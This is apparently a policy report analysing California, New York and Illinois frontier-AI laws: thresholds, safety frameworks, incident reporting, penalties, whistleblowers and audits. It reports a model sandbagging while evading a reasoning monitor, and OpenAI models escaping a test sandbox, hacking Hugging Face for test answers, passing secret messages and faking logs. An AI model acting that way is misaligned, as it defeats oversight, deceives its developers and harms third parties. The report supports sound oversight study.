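In SB 53's findings, California's legislators partly conceded Newsom's earlier point that small models may be as dangerous as large ones. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may require more legislation.

The main argument for using computation is that a company can estimate it before training starts, but can only find out what a model can do by testing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom appointed after his veto, accepts that thresholds are imperfect and calls for "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Epoch AI considers training computation a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score better on benchmarks. *Domestic frontier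 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, which limits the burden of regulation.

The threshold of 10^26 operations determines which companies have to look for danger, and the large ones must then explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The threshold therefore doesn't have to identify dangerous models by itself. This is a good way to handle models above the threshold, but it does nothing about dangerous models below it.

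Developers can stay below the laws' computation threshold in several ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos that describes four: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers questions. The state laws count computation used for fine-tuning, which limits the first method, but they do not count computation used after training.

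Developers can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Curl warns that a company could train a large teacher and release only a student that falls below the threshold. The law would still cover the company, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover internal use of its frontier models. But the company could release the student without a transparency report. The gap is wider when a company distills another company's model, because it may never train a model above 10^26 operations itself. Curl suggests counting the teacher's computation toward the student's total, but admits that officials would find it hard to trace.

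Over time, a fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's median forecast assumes that the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, and it projects 235 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. Many of them would be well behind the frontier. The revenue test reduces this problem, since a small company with an unremarkable model in 2030 would have only the basic duties.

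### Small companies and foreign ones

The revenue test is also weak, because a company's sales are a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The legislature's stated reason for the test was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Few companies can meet the computation test without also meeting the revenue test, because training at this scale is so expensive, but a laboratory funded by investors could. If it kept its models to itself, it would not have to publish a safety framework, and without a release it would not have to publish a transparency report either, so the public might learn nothing about its work. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not face a fine under these acts for failing to do so.

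The frontier laws can cover foreign developers, but are hard to enforce against them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that California and Illinois set no minimum level of activity in the state, and New York's law covers any model deployed there even in part. Deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, a definition that fits publishing open weights well. A Chinese company that put a large enough model online would therefore probably be covered. But a state attorney general would have little leverage over a company with no American business, and could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

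Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and that the strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. This lag gives the state laws some indirect value, because officials may learn from a published risk assessment of a leading American model what open models will be able to do half a year later. They would have only short notice, and the assessment would not make the open models safer.

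### How the definitions can change

California's main answer to these objections is a yearly review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. In August, the State of California's official record of these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still listed none as filed.

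*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments by the legal research institute LawAI on the experts' draft, stressed the need for such updates because more efficient training and distillation can make a numerical threshold obsolete. But the department can only recommend them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. A change now requires a new bill, which would face the same lobbying and possible veto as the last one.

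The department also has to consider that keeping a computation test would help companies tell in advance whether the law covers them, but would make coverage hard for outsiders to verify. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the training computation that companies report. For now, officials depend largely on the companies' own figures and outside estimates like Epoch AI's.

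The New York and Illinois agencies can use their own yearly reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029, to recommend changes. If California changed its threshold first, the three laws would differ until the other two legislatures made the same change.

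## What developers must publish about safety

A large frontier developer must write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The act made the practice compulsory and forbade companies to mislead people about it. California's version has applied since January 2026, so it is the only one of the three with a record to examine.

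### Ten subjects, and one company's answers

In California, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The act doesn't define a good approach. For example, a company must explain how it uses third parties to assess danger, but it would probably still comply if it wrote that it seldom used them.

OpenAI published its plan for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The plan also serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table compares the plan with the act's ten subjects.

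| Subject in SB 53 | What OpenAI wrote | Match |
|---|---|---|
| National, international and industry standards | Names two general risk standards (ISO 42001 and one from the US agency NIST) and METR's proposal for scaling policies | Yes, briefly |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, described in words; most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory" | Yes |
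| Safeguards based on the assessments | No release if the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, which OpenAI doesn't define | Yes, in general terms |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Tests before release, and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk | Yes for release, less clearly for internal use |
| Use of third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Yes, without a commitment |
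| Updates to the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | Review every 12 months; the criteria for new reports are mostly for EU law | Partly |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, approval by several people, logging and monitoring | Yes, in detail |
| Critical safety incidents | A response plan covering detection, investigation and reporting | Yes |
| Internal governance | Names the legal entity responsible and refers readers to another document for more on release decisions | Yes, briefly |
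| Risk from internal use | Covers internal models "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight | Partly |

OpenAI's framework matches SB 53 least closely on internal use. The act covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with a model circumventing oversight as one example, while the framework mentions only circumvention. OpenAI also describes severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the act counts serious injuries along with deaths. OpenAI goes further than the act on cyberattacks because its tiers include help for human attackers.

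OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as a separate document. OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and says it includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The duty to comply applies most clearly to the document a company designates as its legal framework, so that duty may not cover some of these companies' most prominent safety promises.

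### Changing the plan

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act doesn't define "material", specify which version binds the developer in the meantime, or require the developer to list what it changed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how well companies explain changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, counting a change as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. Companies published some account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64 percent of those changes, someone who read only the company's account would not have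 learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure is 30 percent without the changes that the company mentioned only in general terms. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the stricter measure, companies did not announce 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined its threshold for models that speed up AI research relative to the pace of progress in 2020–2024, such as a doubling of that pace. It replaced this with a reference to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

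Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Other models largely agreed with Zhu on whether and how a commitment had changed, but much less on how fully the company had announced the change, so the 64 percent figure is less reliable than the finding that most changes weakened commitments. The study is also poor evidence about compliance with SB 53, because several revisions came before the act, and for Anthropic and OpenAI Zhu traced the voluntary policies, not the documents they wrote for California.

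Zhu observes that the changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check whether the changelog is accurate. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions online.

### The report that comes with each model

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. A company can put all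 of this in a system card, the technical and safety document that usually accompanies a new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, 2026, the day the company released the model. OpenAI's framework gives the name "Safety and Security Model Report" to its transparency reports and treats system cards as a place for further detail, so routine facts such as supported languages could go in either document. The card has material for each of the four summaries required of large developers:

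- **Assessments.** OpenAI tested the model's abilities in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in improving AI systems. One test consisted of 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments.
- **Results.** Astra reached "Critical", the top level of the Preparedness Framework, in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry. It stayed below "High" in AI self-improvement. On the virology questions it scored 56 percent, against the 31 percent that OpenAI uses to represent a strong human expert.
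- **Outside evaluators.** The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, and the security company Gray Swan tested its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content. The institute had limited time and could not complete some of its tests.
- **Other steps.** OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its use and required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use.

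Some of the findings are unflattering. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught this in fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed in secret. This disclosure is useful to outsiders, but it is hard to credit SB 53 for it because OpenAI was publishing system cards before the law existed.

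### What the public doesn't see

Companies may remove passages from these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require approval for redactions.

Models that a company uses only internally are a bigger gap. The transparency report isn't due until outsiders get access, so a company can use a powerful model for months without publishing a report. OpenAI was concerned enough about this period that it at first restricted its own staff's use of Astra.

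California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the act doesn't specify what it should do with these summaries.

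*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check them. It argues that companies still have little reason to mislead, because regulators can use their written reports and published frameworks as evidence if a claim later turns out to be false. This deterrent depends on somebody discovering the false claim, most likely through an employee or an accident. It is also weaker when the company's wording is vague, as in a framework that covers internal models only "in some cases".

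### Why a company can be sued over its own plan

Before SB 53, safety frameworks were voluntary, and a company could abandon its own without breaking any state AI law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. It also prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The attorney general can seek fines from large developers that break any of these rules.

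Suppose a framework promises that the company will test before release whether each new model can help with biological weapons. A company that skips the test breaks the first clause, and if it then reports that the model passed, it also breaks the second. Without the second clause, the company could lie to hide the first violation at little extra risk.

A blog post or an interview could also violate the ban, which isn't limited to the documents that the act requires. This narrows the gap left when a developer keeps two frameworks. Even if SB 53 doesn't oblige OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework, a false claim to have followed it could violate the ban, because the claim would be about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

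The act exempts statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Vague promises are a more serious limit because they are hard to break. OpenAI wrote that it "may" consult outside experts, so it could consult none without contradicting itself. Fortune (2026) reported that when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with a model it released in early 2026, the company denied it and called the relevant wording in its Preparedness Framework ambiguous.

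### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law may require more specific disclosures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle them. No court has interpreted that phrase yet, but the attorney general could cite it to argue that some entries in OpenAI's framework are too vague.

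New York's new office also has more control over the confidential summaries. A company needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, and the office can share the summaries with other parts of government. California's act expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and employees' reports. The New York office can also consider new publication duties, such as requiring developers to publish information about what happened after a critical safety incident.

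The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording for the framework but delayed the duty to publish one until January 2028. It did not delay transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide to the signed act, notes that companies must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then compare models without copying figures by hand. In Illinois, companies also need the state's agreement to use a different schedule for internal-use summaries, and auditors will be able to read the unredacted documents.

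Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models across the country. If a company writes one framework for all three states, Californians could also get the detail that New York requires.

### Is disclosure enough?

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk for companies. OpenAI says its model Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided its safeguards were good enough and released the model. SB 53 required the company to disclose its assessment and follow its own framework, but gave no official the power to overrule it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with ten principles for governing AI and found only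 partial or vague alignment. It calls the result "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law built on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

Defenders reply that nobody knows enough yet to write good technical rules into a statute. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill's "trust but verify" approach with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Astra's system card offers some support for this view. OpenAI was replacing two of its three tests for advanced biological design with new ones it considered more informative and more relevant to real threats. It was also thinking about dropping two simpler biology tests, because models' scores on them may have become too high to reveal much. A law that had named those tests in 2025 would already need amending. This is a reason not to write particular tests into law, but legislators could still forbid releases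 that pose an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done, without specifying the tests.

Critics also object that companies write the rules the state will judge them by. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that the public has to trust companies to set the thresholds, measure the risks honestly and act on what they find, while investors push them to put returns first. The two clauses that make a plan binding may make this worse, because a company that makes specific promises takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

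Comparing companies offers a partial check on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It argues that when some companies already publish detailed thresholds or hire outside auditors, others can't easily call such commitments impractical or premature. The study assessed the written frameworks, not whether companies followed them, and came out just before SB 53 took effect.

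A later assessment supports the critics more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated more complete frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and that the institute had found companies weakening important commitments as their models improved.

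SB 53 allows companies to weaken their commitments if they publish and explain the change. Its defenders can fairly say that outsiders could score and compare the frameworks only because companies had published them, and that weakened commitments are easier to notice when the originals were public. These scores and comparisons could also help legislators write stricter rules later. But most of them rely on documents that companies were publishing anyway, so the law itself has added little so far.

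Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the paperwork burdens developers without making models safer. CSIS lists a lighter compliance burden among the reasons for a single federal framework. The burden of SB 53 looks modest for the largest companies, because they had already written most of the material and can reuse their system cards. OpenAI wrote one framework for both California and Europe. Anthropic has praised the act for letting companies choose their own safety measures and for sparing smaller firms. The claim that the paperwork doesn't make models safer is harder to answer, because no study has yet shown that it does.

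At least one weakness would be easy to fix. Zhu proposes that companies list all material changes to their commitments, say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not of the largest one. New York's office could probably require such a list under its existing powers.

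## Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

The three frontier laws also require developers to report serious incidents involving frontier models to the state. These reports could show whether a company's safety framework works in practice. But the laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that, according to California officials, SB 53 did not cover the best-known case of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

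### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. In SB 53, the California Legislature listed four kinds of event:

- Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
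- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a company may have to report before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft, even though the thieves could now run the model without its safeguards. The company would also not have to report a model that escaped and destroyed $900 million of data without deceiving its developer, because property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion.

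### From discovery to the state

Frontier developers of any size must report incidents. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than Cal OES.

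The report can be very brief. It gives the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where the public can also file reports, though the office doesn't have to review the public's reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
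|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
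| Deadline if life is at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly summaries begin | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, with its own court remedies | None | Yes, without its own court remedies |

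*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour deadline one of several "marked departures" from California's law, SB 53. The laws also differ in when the reporting period begins, which may matter just as much. SB 53 gives developers 15 days but doesn't specify how sure they must be before they have "discovered" an incident. If a company spent a month working out whether its model had deceived it, the company could argue that the 15 days began at the end of that month. In New York and Illinois, the period begins once the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred.

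New York's new office is part of a department that otherwise supervises banks and insurers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, large developers must file statements with the office that list their own offices, three contacts and, for a privately held company, every owner of 5 percent or more. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for operating without a statement. It can also issue rules, which may let it require reports of events that the statute doesn't cover.

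Cal OES has much less power to write rules. SB 53 expressly lets it write only rules that would allow companies to follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. California's yearly review of definitions also doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois would also accept an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois would do so only if the federal rules require comparable independent audits.

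### What the public will see

In all three states, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. California officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Readers will probably learn how many incidents there were and roughly what kind, but not which companies or models were involved. The law covers so few companies that even an anonymous description of one incident could identify the developer, so officials have a reason to write very little. SB 53 doesn't require any public summary of the confidential assessments of internal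 use.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. The models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

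Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the OpenAI incident with the legal definition. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. It has three conditions:

1. **The model deceived its developer.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
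2. **The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception.
3. **The incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

They conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and describes SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading is too broad because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself.

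The case for a report became stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs seem clearly to deceive the people who rely on them. There is also a fair argument that the third condition was met, because unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control are both listed causes of catastrophic risk, and the deception category requires evidence of increased risk rather than an actual catastrophe. An official could reasonably have decided either way.

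California decided that the incident was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on August 10, before the METR investigation came out, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Mission Local reported that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

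None of the three companies is known to have said it filed a report under SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. OpenAI later promised to give "relevant government authorities" a technical report, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI did not say in either statement that it had filed an incident report with Cal OES. Filings are confidential, so a company could have made one without outsiders knowing. Reporting duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun.

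A mandatory report might not have added much. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on July 21, the day the breach became public, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 24 and California's on August 5. By then the public already knew more than the law requires a company to report. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a short statement would not answer, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings.

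The outside investigators could answer only some of these questions. OpenAI limited their work to 18 days from late June to mid-July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. They would also let agencies investigate and adjust the rules. Companies could send a brief notice first and the details later, so that reporting doesn't interfere with containing the problem. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026).

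A broader reporting duty could backfire, because a company that reports only what its own risk assessments find has a reason to make them less thorough. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for the assessments, along with anonymous, aggregated reporting so that companies don't suffer for finding a problem. Anonymity would also keep the public from learning which companies had the problem.

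### What a violation costs

In California, a large frontier developer faces a fine if it makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report an incident, publish or send a required document, or follow its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action.

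A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which a company counts as large. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002 percent. The $3 million limit for later violations in New York and Illinois is 0.006 percent of that company's revenue. California would have to prove 500 violations, and win the maximum fine for each, to reach 1 percent. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so if a company ignored its framework for a month, the state and the company could dispute whether that was one violation or thirty.

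Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm would have been at least $10 million, which is 10 percent of the lowest training cost the bill covered.

If a company's framework requires one more week of testing before a release, and each week of sales is worth $20 million, skipping the test would bring in 20 times the maximum fine. The company could also face a lawsuit that exposes internal documents and drives away customers, and SB 53 leaves claims under other laws in place. But a company that successfully hides an incident pays nothing, so enforcement depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak up.

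### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify and a salesperson would not, but it is less clear whether an engineer who trains models would. For these protections, the act uses a somewhat broader definition of an incident, which includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage.

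A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, although Cal OES handles the incident reports. Illinois's list includes its emergency management agency.

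California law already protected employees in any job who report violations of the law. SB 53 mainly adds protection for employees who warn about activity that is dangerous but legal. This matters because a company can release a hazardous model without breaking the act, and the older law might not have protected a researcher who warned the attorney general about it.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused.

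An employee who suffers retaliation in California can sue. The employee first has to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the firing or other retaliation. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

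Illinois copied the ban on retaliation and the internal channel almost word for word, but it left out these court remedies and doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine. An employee there would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place.

### Complaints, investigations and a lawsuit

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had violated the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune, the company's Preparedness Framework requires such models to have special safeguards meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

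OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It also said the safety report published with the model clarified the ambiguous wording. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can choose and change their own plans but must not break them or lie about them.

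The dispute is about whether OpenAI's safety report explained an existing rule or replaced it. OpenAI probably complied if the report explained the rule. But if the report replaced it, OpenAI had to publish and justify the change, and releasing the model under the old wording may have been a violation. Good faith would not necessarily excuse that violation, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework.

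The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but it is not known to have acted on the complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building his staff's capacity for such cases. That same month, he told Reuters he was creating an AI accountability program while his office investigated xAI over sexual images made without consent (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

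The Hugging Face incident brought a much stronger response, which began in states without frontier laws. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 attorneys general told OpenAI on August 3 to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers. They said the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They also demanded that it stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could do so safely. Developers use such tests to find out whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, so a long halt would leave OpenAI and regulators knowing less about what its models can do.

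Alabama, one of the 15, then issued a subpoena in an investigation based on consumer protection law, as the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on August 21. California opened a formal investigation in late summer and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more broadly. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to expand its investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

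In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta also calls the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). In law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public, and a court can order whoever is responsible to stop it.

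A nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. The accusation that OpenAI misled the public resembles a claim under SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's older consumer protection laws also prohibit deceptive claims. Those general laws may give the state more leverage over OpenAI than SB 53 does, since a court order to change how the company tests its models could cost it far more than a $1 million fine.

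## Independent audits of developers

A state can fine a company for breaking its safety framework only if someone discovers the violation. Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors to check for violations. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315 requires only large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well into 2028 or later. The Illinois framework requirement starts on the same day, so the first auditors will have little history under Illinois law to examine, although the companies will have had California frameworks for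 two years.

A developer chooses its own auditor and doesn't need the state's approval. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm with no safety researchers on staff could qualify if it had experience hiring them as contractors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the results.

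### Checking compliance, not testing the model

The auditor examines whether the company has complied with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, confidential summaries of internal use, redactions and the ban on false statements. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are elsewhere in the act, so the auditor doesn't have to check them directly.

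The act doesn't require the auditor to test the model. It gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't mention access to models. An auditor could test a model to check one of the company's claims if the company agreed, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge how dangerous the model is or whether the company should have released it.

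Anthropic proposed a broader review in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under the proposal, evaluators would get access to a company's most capable models and publish their own view of the danger, including where they disagree with the company. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal would work similarly.

The Illinois auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. DLA Piper points out that the act doesn't define "internal controls". In accounting, the term means procedures that prevent or detect mistakes and misconduct. A rule that no manager can release a model alone would be one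 example.

### How an audit could work

Take an invented company whose framework promises to test the final version of every new model for help with biological weapons before release. If a model answers more than half the questions correctly, a safety committee must approve extra safeguards. The company releases a model on March 10. Its auditor might work through the promise like this:

1. **What did the company promise, and for which models?** The auditor obtains the version of the framework in force on March 10. The auditor also takes a list of the year's models from the company's release records, so that the company can't leave one out.
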